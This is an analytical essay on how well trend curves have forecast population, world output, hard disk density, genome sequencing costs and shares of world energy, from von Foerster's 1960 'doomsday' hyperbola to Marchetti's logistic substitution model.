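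On the conditional reading, a forecaster can use such a curve for the ten or fifteen years in which today's techniques are likely to dominate, especially if there is separate evidence such as falling discoveries. The forecaster can't use it to predict the total, because any later rise would count as a change in conditions, much as it did for Pearl. On Deming's reading, even the shorter forecast would be unjustified.

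Fix takes a middle position. He accepts that oil is finite and that production must eventually peak for good, but he thinks technology and social change affect total production and the shape of the curve. He prefers to watch the industry itself, and he points out that the number of wells drilled each year has fallen during the shale boom. He expects a second American peak soon if that continues.

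The price of oil also complicates that forecast. In January 2026, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecast that American oil would sell for $52 a barrel in 2026 and $50 in 2027, and EIA (2026) expected output to slip to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. By July, EIA expected the 2026 price to average $88 and had raised its 2027 output forecast to 14.2 million barrels a day, partly because of the higher price and partly because shale wells were still becoming more productive.

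## The doomsday equation and the date of 13 November 2026

Pearl and Hubbert both expected growth to slow as it neared a limit. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a forecast in Science with no such limit. They fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that the curve reached infinity late in 2026. The paper's title gives the date as Friday 13 November.

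### Why cooperation might speed up growth

They accepted that the logistic curve worked for fruit flies in milk bottles. But flies can only compete with one another, whereas people communicate and can form coalitions. Borrowing from game theory, the three argued that a closely linked population acts like a single player with nature as its opponent. More people might mean a stronger coalition, with fewer hazards and better living conditions, so the percentage growth rate would rise with the population:

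dN/dt = (aN^(1/k))N

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" models world population, N, as a hyperbola, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t is time and K and k are constants. It calls t₀, the date at which N becomes infinite, doomsday.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, left out any that seemed to copy another, and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. The result was

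N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of 7 percent.

The three calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten, since they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That percentage is measured in calendar years since the birth of Christ, but under the formula the population doubles about five times in the first 1,960 years and infinitely many times in the 67 that remained.

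Newer data also cast doubt on the idea that one process drove population growth for two thousand years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 to 2000, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030, and attributes the start of that growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He needs a separate, slower curve for earlier centuries, which gives about 190 million people in the year 1, twice the 95 million that the 1960 formula gives. The 1960 formula's close fit therefore depended partly on which ancient estimates the 1960 paper used.

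### The formula against the count

The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual population, in billions. The third column gives a simpler forecast, which starts from the actual population in 1960 and assumes growth of about 20 percent in every later decade, the same as in the 1950s.

| Date | 1960 formula | Exponential at the 1950s rate | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
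| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| July 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 10.2 | 8.3 |

The figure for 1987 comes from BRF's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, which dates the five-billionth person to 11 July of that year. The figure for 2026 comes from DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

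For three decades the formula seemed to hold up. James Serrin reported in *Science* in 1975 that population was on or ahead of the formula's schedule, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby reported in the same journal that it was still ahead. The world reached five billion people more than two years earlier than the formula predicted.

But the exponential was at least as accurate on both occasions. The exponential starts from the true count, while the formula starts 7 percent too low. Raising the whole hyperbola by 7 percent corrects this and gives 3.9 billion for 1975 and 5.1 billion for 1987, about as accurate as the exponential. So neither check could show that growth was hyperbolic. By 2000 the raised hyperbola gives 7.4 billion, and the exponential is clearly more accurate.

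The formula's failure was visible in the percentage growth rate before it was visible in the population count. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, whereas on a hyperbola it can only rise. The formula implied growth of 1.7 percent in 1968, so the population was then pulling ahead of the curve, and this lead hid the change for another quarter of a century. The formula caught up with the count at about the start of 1994, when it gave 5.6 billion, about the same number as *Population Question Revisited* (Moffett 1994) gave for that year. By 2020 the formula required growth of 14 percent a year.

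Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. The 1960 argument assumed that a larger and better organized population would keep using its success to grow faster. Roodman notes that for most of history new ideas led mainly to more people, but that in the last century or so most of the world has become richer while women have had fewer children. This shift from high birth and death rates to low ones is called the demographic transition. The three were right that technology would keep most people fed, but the growth rate did not keep climbing as they expected.

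### The warning and the joke

The date was partly a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that the original paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The date could therefore fall anywhere from 2021 to 2032, so an uneventful 13 November did not refute the prediction. The size of the population did, because even if doomsday moves to the end of that range and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives 33 billion people in November 2026, far more than the actual number.

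The paper was also a serious warning. Its subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and its last page discussed how to prevent that. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve unless they set up a control mechanism, which the paper called a "peoplo-stat". In 1960 this meant halving the birth rate, to an average of slightly more than two children per family. They mentioned proposals for legislation and heavier taxes on large families. Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, but the paper itself recommended smaller families. Von Foerster and his colleagues did not foresee how far birth rates would fall without any worldwide control.

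Readers disagreed from the start about how seriously to take the paper. TIME said in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. The demographer Ansley Coale wrote to Science in 1961 that most of his colleagues had taken the paper for a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, von Foerster and his two co-authors replied that birth and death rates alone might explain fruit flies but not people, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist to explain the equations. The exchange continued into 1962, when they published an article on the difference between projections and forecasts, according to Umpleby in *Papers on World Population*.

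By 2024, a post on the social network Threads had claimed that the world would end on 13 November 2026. Faktoje (2024), a fact-checking organization, rated the claim false. The post also misstated the mathematics, describing a population that doubled every year.

Rocha (2026), who discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the paper's larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The paper's closing pages support the view that von Foerster wanted people to act and did not expect the population to become infinite. They don't fully support Rocha's claim about prediction, because the paper also predicts with "considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations. It presents the curve as a real regularity that only deliberate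 action would break.

### What infinity rules out

The number of people is always finite, so the formula was certain to fail before doomsday, but this sets only a latest possible date for the failure. The 1960 formula gives one person for every square meter of land about eleven hours before doomsday, so lack of standing room rules the formula out only for the last half day. A limit on births is stricter. If half of all people are female, each of them has a baby every year and nobody dies, the population grows by 50 percent a year. The formula passes that rate in late 2024. The real growth rate began to fall in 1968, more than half a century before either limit applied.

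A formula that ends in infinity must fail at some point, but not necessarily soon. A critic in Napoleon's time could have correctly objected that such a formula ended in infinity, yet growth would still have accelerated for another century and a half.

The date is also uncertain, because changing the exponent can compensate for changing the date. Yakovenko reports that the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with the date of infinite population set at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonable fit with doomsday in about 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

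The hyperbola alone can't show when population growth will depart from it. Yakovenko suggests using the length of a human life. On a hyperbola, the time growth takes shrinks towards zero, and he argues that the process must change once this time is about as short as a lifetime. This gives roughly the right period, but he proposed it after the slowdown. His revised curve replaces infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The population had already reached about 8.3 billion in October 2026. He fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations, but the difference is probably too small for the forecast to hold. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

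### Roodman's version for the world economy

David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, revived the hyperbola in 2020 for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought output measured people's capacity to innovate better than population did. His estimates, in 1990 dollars, run from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, produced by 4 million people living at subsistence, to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

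A simple hyperbola fitted this history very well. It reached $500 trillion in 2037 and infinity in 2047. To reach $500 trillion by 2037 from its actual 2019 level, the world economy would have to grow by about 11 percent a year, three times its average rate since 2000.

Roodman then added chance to the equation. In his version, output changes at each moment by an expected amount, which can grow faster than output itself, plus a random shock that carries forward into later growth. Economists use similar mathematics to price stock options. He estimated the constants from the historical data and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Some took off thousands of years earlier or later than others, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

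He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Starting from 2019, however, the model gave a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of never reaching infinity. Its median date for infinity was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. These figures, like the margin of error in 1960, assume that the equation has the right form.

Roodman's hindcast suggests that his model is at least incomplete. He fitted it to the data before each date from 1600 onwards and checked where the next value fell in the model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data. All four values since 1990 were low, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

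Roodman could support his curve with economic theory instead of borrowing only its shape. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles the first three, output doubles. If it also doubles technology, which makes the other inputs more productive, output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much, which raises every input from 2 units to 6 and output from 4 to 36. Growth accelerates because output feeds back into technology. The economist Robert Solow's standard model avoids this acceleration by letting technology improve at a fixed rate that does not depend on output.

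Roodman does not expect output to become infinite in 2047. Inventions take time to spread, which alone would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He also thinks the model that best fits the past may be wrong for the future. He concludes that the economy is unstable over the long run, and he names AI as the most plausible cause of another explosion. Forecasters have since fitted hyperbolic curves to AI capability.

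The demographic transition also weakens the case for extrapolating his curve. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in output per person in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years, even though total world output accelerated over the last 10,000. Davidson argues that the transition can explain both. Extra output used to lead to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Once families stopped growing with income, that loop broke for both world output and von Foerster's population curve.

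## Moore's law applied to hard disks, gene sequencing and other technologies

Many technology forecasters assume a constant percentage improvement each year, which is simpler than what Pearl, Hubbert or von Foerster assumed. They usually take the idea from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn recount in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* that he changed this to every two years in 1975, and that this version became Moore's law. Doubling every two years means growing by about 41 percent a year. Forecasters now also use the name for any exponential fall in the cost of a technology.

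### What kept chips on the trend

Chip makers print all the transistors on a chip together, so a chip's cost depends much more on its area than on the number of transistors. If engineers make each transistor 30 percent shorter and narrower, about twice as many fit in the same space. Farmer and Lafond point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) that smaller transistors also run faster and use less power. Customers therefore had a reason to buy each new generation, and their money paid for work on the next one.

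The industry also planned around the trend. From the early 1990s American chip makers published a joint roadmap, which became international later in the decade. It listed the equipment and materials manufacturers would need to stay on schedule, and when they would need them. A supplier who expected everyone else to meet those dates had good reason to meet them too, so the forecast helped bring about the progress it described.

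Sustaining Moore's law took more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If research effort had stayed constant, the percentage growth rate of chip density would presumably have fallen.

Moore's law has predicted chip transistor counts well in at least one short test. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a study that fitted the law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the study's prediction intervals.

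Hard disks had several of the same advantages. Makers could shrink the patch of disk that holds one bit, and personal computers gave them a mass market. They also had targets. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* describes one, the density goal that the engineer Mark Kryder set for his university research center in 1990. Gene sequencing had a target too, a price of $1,000 per genome, and its main American public funder gave grants toward it from 2004. But sequencing had no single part that engineers could keep shrinking, and its largest gain came from a change of method. Almost none of these causes apply to Japanese beer or the plastic PVC, yet their costs also fell, by about 3 and 7 percent a year respectively in Farmer and Lafond's data.

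### The hard disk of 2020

Disk density rose from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion in 2005. It doubled every 1.9 years on average, almost exactly Moore's rate, and the trend became known as Kryder's law.

In *After Hard Drives-What Comes Next?*, Kryder and Kim (2009) examined whether any of 13 newer kinds of memory could undercut disks by 2020. Kryder had been chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. For the comparison, they assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40 percent a year. Their abstract projects a 2.5-inch drive with two disks that stores about 40 terabytes and costs about $40. Zyga (2009), in *What Comes After Hard Drives?*, reported the same study's figure as more than 14 terabytes for about the same price. Growth of 40 percent a year for eleven years multiplies capacity by 40, which would turn the typical 500-gigabyte drive of 2009 into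 a 20-terabyte one.

The forecast was far too high on any of these figures. Blocks and Files reports that the standard data-center drive held 16 terabytes at the start of 2020 and that makers had 18 and 20 terabyte models by the end of the year. These were 3.5-inch drives, and part of their capacity came from extra platters. Manufacturers had gone from seven platters to nine in their largest drives, according to Tom's Hardware. A 20-terabyte drive with nine platters stores a little over 2 terabytes on each, compared with the 7 or 20 that the forecast required. Even if a 2.5-inch platter could hold as much, a two-platter drive would have stored less than 5 terabytes.

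The forecast also implied a price of $1 to $3 per terabyte. Backblaze, a backup company that buys disks in bulk, paid $33 per terabyte in 2017 and still paid $14 in November 2022, according to its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*.

Kryder knew that the main obstacle to denser disks was heat, which can flip a bit if the patch of magnetic grains storing it is too small. In a talk, Kryder (2006) said he expected perpendicular recording, then the newest technique, to reach between 0.5 and 1 trillion bits per square inch. After that, makers would need further innovations such as heat-assisted recording, which uses a laser to warm the spot being written. He was right about the limit. Blocks and Files puts the density of an 18-terabyte drive at 1.02 trillion bits per square inch and describes perpendicular recording as close to a dead end.

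The drive forecast for 2020 required more than three times that density, so it depended on the new recording methods arriving on time, and they were late. In November 2020 the engineer David Rosenthal wrote on DSHR's Blog (2020) that they had still not affected the volume market. He added that for about four years smaller bits had not lowered the cost of storage, and manufacturers had cut costs in other ways. Rosenthal sees each recording method as an S-curve, so disk progress looks exponential only as long as engineers have the next method ready before the current one levels off.

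Demand also weakened. StorageNewsletter credits the huge volume of disks in personal computers with driving down costs, and says that shipments peaked in 2010, as flash memory began to take over consumer devices. Floods in Thailand disrupted disk production from late 2011 and raised prices into 2013. The floods can't explain the whole slowdown, which began in 2010 according to DSHR's Blog (2016). By 2014, disk storage cost more than seven times what it would have cost on the earlier trend.

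Kryder and Kim's comparison of storage technologies proved more accurate than their numerical forecasts. They concluded that disks would probably still be the cheapest storage per terabyte in 2020, and Backblaze was still buying disks by the thousand in 2022. They also expected flash memory to reach its technical limits before 2020, but manufacturers got around those limits by stacking memory cells in layers.

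### The cost of reading a genome

The National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked sequencing costs at the centers it funds since 2001. Its graphs include a line showing what costs would have been if they had followed Moore's law. The line is a benchmark rather than a forecast, but it shows how poorly Moore's law would have predicted sequencing costs.

In the table, this line starts at the 2001 cost and halves every two years. The actual costs for 2001 and 2022 come from DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, which uses the institute's data. The 2016 cost comes from ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, and the 2007 and 2008 costs come from the institute's own spreadsheet.

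| Date | Cost per genome | Moore's-law line |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $11.6 million |
| October 2008 | $340,000 | $8.2 million |
| 2016 | $1,500 | about $560,000 |
| 2022 | $525 | about $74,000 |

For the first six years, sequencing costs fell somewhat faster than Moore's law would predict. Until October 2007 the centers used a chemical method Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s, with machines that read each fragment of DNA in its own thin tube. The data from January 2008 onward come from machines that read enormous numbers of short fragments at once. Costs fell 21-fold in a year, a drop that would take almost nine years under Moore's law.

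Progress then slowed. Between 2016 and 2022 the cost of a genome fell by about 16 percent a year, compared with 29 percent on the Moore's law line. The cost was about 1/370 of the line's value in 2016 and about 1/140 in 2022. According to DataHub, the sequencing company Illumina reached $200 a genome a year later, but that price may not cover everything in the institute's figure, which includes labor, equipment and overheads.

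Extending the 2001 to 2007 trend in sequencing costs would have predicted a cost of about $170,000 per genome in 2016, more than 100 times too high. Extending the following year's trend with the same type of curve would have predicted a cost of less than $40 by late 2011.

The sudden drop also reflects a change in what the institute measured. Its figures since 2008 are for reading human genomes with an existing reference genome as a guide, and assembling one from scratch would take more sequencing. They also leave out quality control and most of the data analysis. The newer machines read only 75 to 150 bases (letters of DNA) at a time, down from 500 to 600, so they have to read the genome about 30 times over instead of 6, but the institute's cost per genome allows for this.

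### Wright's law and the test of 62 technologies

Hard disks and gene sequencing are only two cases, and people remember them partly because they departed from their earlier trends. A fairer test of Moore's law outside computer chips needs many technologies and a rule for choosing them.

It also needs rival curves. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something depends on how much of it people have already made. If x is cumulative production and y is the cost of one unit, then

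y = Bx^(−w)

where B and w are constants. Each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage. Wright's law implies that a company or a government can speed up progress by buying more, whereas Moore's law makes cost depend only on the date.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Three of the laws were Moore's, Wright's and a version of Wright's with a one-year lag. Goddard's law makes cost depend on annual production, so savings come from the scale of current output. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's law combines annual and cumulative production, and Nordhaus's combines cumulative production and time.

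The records covered 10 to 39 years, and the researchers hindcast each law from every possible starting year. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost, so predicting twice the true cost counted the same as predicting half.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. Goddard's law was less accurate at short range. The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was less accurate at long range, probably because its additional constant made it fit chance variation in the early data. Nordhaus's law fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Predictability varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

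Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike for a reason that Devendra Sahal had worked out earlier. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = Ae^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

y = BA^(−w)e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with a rate of wg. For example, if each doubling of production cuts costs by 20 percent and production doubles every three years, costs fall by 20 percent every three years. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Their data therefore can't show whether production causes the savings, because both laws give nearly the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at a steady rate. Disks could be a case where that condition failed, since shipments peaked just as prices began to fall more slowly.

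*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws again and found that their forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so switching to Wright's law is unlikely to fix a bad forecast from Moore's law.

### How the error grows

The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of cost. This treats a bad year as temporary and expects the cost to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead treat cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

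ln y(t) = ln y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock shifts all later costs, because the cost does not return to its earlier trend. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest cost plus τ times μ.

The variance of the forecast error has two parts. The shocks of τ separate years add up to K²τ. The forecaster must also estimate the drift from m past changes, which has a variance of K²/m, and the mistake grows in proportion to the horizon, which adds K²τ²/m. The typical error in ln y is therefore

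K√(τ + τ²/m)

At short horizons the accumulated shocks matter most. Once the horizon is longer than the past record, the uncertainty about the trend matters more.

Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only the latest five yearly changes, to make as many forecasts as possible. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attributed this to shocks that tend to carry over into the next year, and found that a single carry-over value of 0.63 for all technologies matched the errors well.

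In Farmer and Lafond's data, 20 years of hard disk prices give a drift of −0.58, a fall of 44 percent a year, and a K of 0.32. A forecaster in 2009 could have started from the $114 per terabyte that Backblaze paid that year. For the 2022 price, τ is 13 and m is 19, so τ + τ²/m is 21.9 and the typical error is 0.32 × √21.9 = 1.5, or a factor of 4.5 in either direction. Including the carry-over raises the error to 2.0, or a factor of 7.5. The table uses this larger error, and its ranges extend two standard deviations either way, so they should contain the true price about 95 percent of the time.

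| Year | Years ahead | Middle forecast, per terabyte | 95 percent range | Backblaze paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | $64 | $33 to $123 | |
| 2013 | 4 | $11 | $1.80 to $69 | |
| 2017 | 8 | $1.10 | $0.06 to $20 | $33 |
| 2022 | 13 | $0.06 | $0.001 to $3.40 | $14 |

By 2022 the top of the forecast range is more than 3,000 times the bottom, and the actual price is still four times the top. Backblaze's purchase prices are a different data series from Farmer and Lafond's, so the comparison is rough, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The price Backblaze paid fell by about 14 percent a year from 2009 to 2022.

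This is one technology, chosen because its trend broke, and a 95 percent range should fail for two or three of the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks aren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their pooled results support this.

However, they chose the 53 technologies from a list of 66 by keeping those whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have made this selection. The 13 they left out included nuclear electricity, which became about 14 percent more expensive each year in their data. The test therefore measures how well forecasters do when a technology keeps improving, but not how often a promising technology stops improving.

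Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. Sequencing had the fastest average fall in cost, 57 percent a year, and the largest shocks, typically a factor of 2.3 in either direction. They suggest that this could reflect a trade-off between risk and return, as in investment, or that rapid improvement could amplify fluctuations. Either way, forecasts based on the trend of a very fast-improving technology need very wide error bars.

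### Experts and newer tests

Forecasters often ask experts instead of extrapolating a trend. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made at various dates, with the actual costs in 2019. Models based on Moore's and Wright's laws did better overall than the experts. Their ranges included the actual cost much more often, and their middle forecasts were closer to it.

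Both the expert and model forecasts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. Extrapolating past rates cannot predict such a change, so the exponential underestimated progress here, whereas Kryder and Kim's overestimated it.

Models also need past data to extrapolate from, but CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that for emerging technologies experts are often the only source of information. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for using expert judgment that Sievert and colleagues proposed in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customizing, which they can judge more reliably than future costs.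 The researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for similar technologies. For wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

Forecasters who use Wright's law must also decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* examines this choice for electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. A forecaster can assume that costs for each country or variant fall only with its own production, or that they all fall with total world production. These assumptions can give very different cost forecasts even when the saving per doubling of production is the same.

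*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tested three versions of Wright's law and one of Moore's law on past data for individual countries. For its forecasts, it used a version of Wright's law that predicts the global average cost from global deployment.

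## Logistic forecasts of energy sources, from Marchetti to solar power

Pearl had to estimate his population ceiling from his own curve, and Hubbert needed geologists to estimate his. Forecasters of market share don't need to estimate a ceiling, because no product can take more than 100 percent of its market. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric, published a rule for how a new product's market share grows as it replaces an old one.

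### The Fisher-Pry rule

Suppose a new product has a share f of the market and the old product has the rest, 1 − f. Fisher and Pry assumed that the new product's percentage growth is proportional to the share the old one still holds:

df/dt = af(1 − f)

This is Verhulst's equation with the ceiling fixed at 1. The ratio of the two shares then grows exponentially:

f/(1 − f) = e^(at + b)

Here a sets the speed of the substitution and b sets its date. When the ratio is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the whole substitution is a straight line, so two observations are enough to draw it.

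The ratio of the two products' market shares equals the ratio of their sales. The rule therefore holds whenever sales of the new product grow faster than sales of the old one by a constant margin, even if the whole market is growing or shrinking.

In West Germany after the Second World War, for example, oil took about 25 years to grow from 1 percent of the energy market to 50 percent, according to Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*. The ratio rose from 1/99 to 1, so a is ln 99/25, or 0.18, and the ratio doubled every 3.8 years. By this rule, oil would have had 6 percent of the market after 10 years, 29 percent after 20, 71 percent after 30 and 99 percent after 50. In fact, oil's share peaked in about 1973 because natural gas and nuclear power were growing too.

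Fisher and Pry fitted the rule to 17 substitutions, including new ways of making steel, turpentine and paint, and the data lay close to straight lines. Pry later found the same for the basic oxygen furnace, which replaced older steelmaking methods in several countries. These cases show that many substitutions follow the rule once they are well under way. They are weaker evidence that a product which has won a few percent of its market will go on to take all of it, as Fisher and Pry also assumed, because such collections rarely include products that stalled early. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, notes that Fisher and Pry themselves warned of "locked" market segments, which a new product cannot enter.

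### Energy sources as competing species

Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, applied the rule to the world's energy supply in the 1970s. In *Energy scenarios*, Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008) quote him recalling the idea that energy sources might compete like species in a biological niche, a problem mathematical biologists had studied in the 1920s. The analogy holds only if the sources compete for the same customers, as two species might compete for the same food.

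Fisher and Pry's rule covers only two competitors. With five, separate logistic curves would not add up to 100 percent. Marchetti and his colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic solved this by listing the sources in order of arrival: wood, coal, oil, natural gas and nuclear power. In their model, new sources rise along logistic curves and old ones decline along logistic curves. The oldest source that is still gaining share gets whatever the others leave:

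share of the leading source = 1 − sum of all other shares

As the newcomers grow, this remainder peaks and then shrinks. Once its decline is close enough to logistic, the model switches it to a logistic curve, and the next-oldest source takes over the remainder. Marchetti and Nakicenovic worked out these rules from a few cases, then applied them to about 300, from national energy supplies to electric utilities, and reported good fits throughout.

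Using world data from 1860 to 1974, they found that a new source took about 100 years to grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market, so the ratio of its share to the combined share of all other sources doubled only about every 15 years. Wars and depressions moved the shares temporarily, but the shares then returned to their trend lines. The two wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

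Marchetti and Nakicenovic also ran a hindcast, fitting the curves only to world data from 1900 to 1920 and extending them for fifty years, through the Depression and another world war. The curves stayed close to the actual shares. The largest error they reported was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas, which had only 2 percent of the market in 1920. Few of the forecasts described so far passed such a demanding test, but it was weakened by the fact that Marchetti and Nakicenovic already knew the later data when they wrote the rules of their model.

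They expected the oil price rise of 1973 to make little difference, because earlier price changes had not altered the rates of substitution. They suggested that relative prices readjust quickly, but called this a hypothesis that needed deeper study.

### The forecast for 2000 and the outcome

The table compares Marchetti's forecast shares of world energy for about 2000, as reported by Devezas and colleagues, with the actual shares then and in 2025. The 2025 shares are calculated from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), which gives total supply as just over 600 exajoules.

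| Source | Forecast for 2000 | Actual, about 2000 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 33% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 25% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 28% |

The model predicted that coal would fade away and gas would dominate until about 2030. Instead, gas has supplied about a quarter of the world's energy for the past 25 years. Coal has gained share, and the world burned a record amount of it in 2025.

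Some of the national forecasts were even further off. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's curves showed oil virtually disappearing from West Germany, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands by 2000. The researchers recognized that cars would need another fuel and suggested liquefied gas, hydrogen or methanol. Oil was still Germany's largest energy source in 2000.

The forecast for nuclear power was more accurate, though it relied little on the model. Nuclear power's history was too short to fit, so the two researchers looked at construction plans, which implied a share of 5 to 10 percent by 1990, and cautiously assumed 6 percent for 2000. Nuclear power supplied about 5 percent of the world's energy in 2025.

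They also included an imaginary source called "solfus", which could be solar power or nuclear fusion. They assumed its entry date and gave it the same growth rate as nuclear power. In Marchetti's 1987 version, according to Modis, solfus reached 1 percent of the market in the mid-2020s. Solar power produced 8.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, which was a little under 2 percent of total energy supply. The second figure understates solar power's importance because total energy supply, as Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new* (2026) explains, counts all the energy in fossil fuels, including the large part that engines and power stations waste as heat. Marchetti and Nakicenovic counted nuclear electricity at about three times its actual energy to allow for this waste, and doing the same for solar power raises its share to between 4 and 5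 percent.

The date for solfus was therefore roughly right, but it was a guess. The growth rate came from earlier energy sources and has so far been much too low. At that rate, a new source's share grows by less than 5 percent a year, whereas solar generation grew by about 30 percent in 2025. Marchetti and Nakicenovic did expect new sources to grow unusually fast, with outside support, until they reached 2 or 3 percent of the market. Solar growth could still slow to the historical rate, but it shows little sign of doing so.

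### Why substitution stalled

From the mid-1980s, the shares of the main energy sources barely changed. Under the Fisher-Pry rule, this means their growth rates had become nearly equal.

The oil shocks of the 1970s were part of the reason. According to Energy Institute figures, oil supplied 46 percent of the world's energy before 1973 and its consumption was growing by 7.8 percent a year. Growth slowed to 2.2 percent after the first shock, and after the second, in 1979, consumption fell and took ten years to recover. Oil lost share, as the model predicted, but gas did not take its place. Devezas and colleagues report that the energy scholar Vaclav Smil pointed to the worldwide return of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union, Japan's slower growth and China's unexpected gains in efficiency.

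Total demand also grew more slowly than forecasters had expected. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews American energy forecasts made in the 1970s and shows that actual energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the forecast range. Forecasters had not foreseen how much energy the economy could save by becoming more efficient. Slow growth probably protected the older energy sources, because a country that needs few additional power stations has fewer chances to adopt a new fuel.

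The biological analogy also had a weakness. Devezas and colleagues note that the main uses of oil and gas are complementary, with oil powering vehicles and gas providing heat. A gas supplier can't win over drivers whose cars run on petrol. As high prices pushed oil out of heating and power generation, more of its remaining market was in transport, where it had almost no competition. Fisher and Pry's locked segments describe this well.

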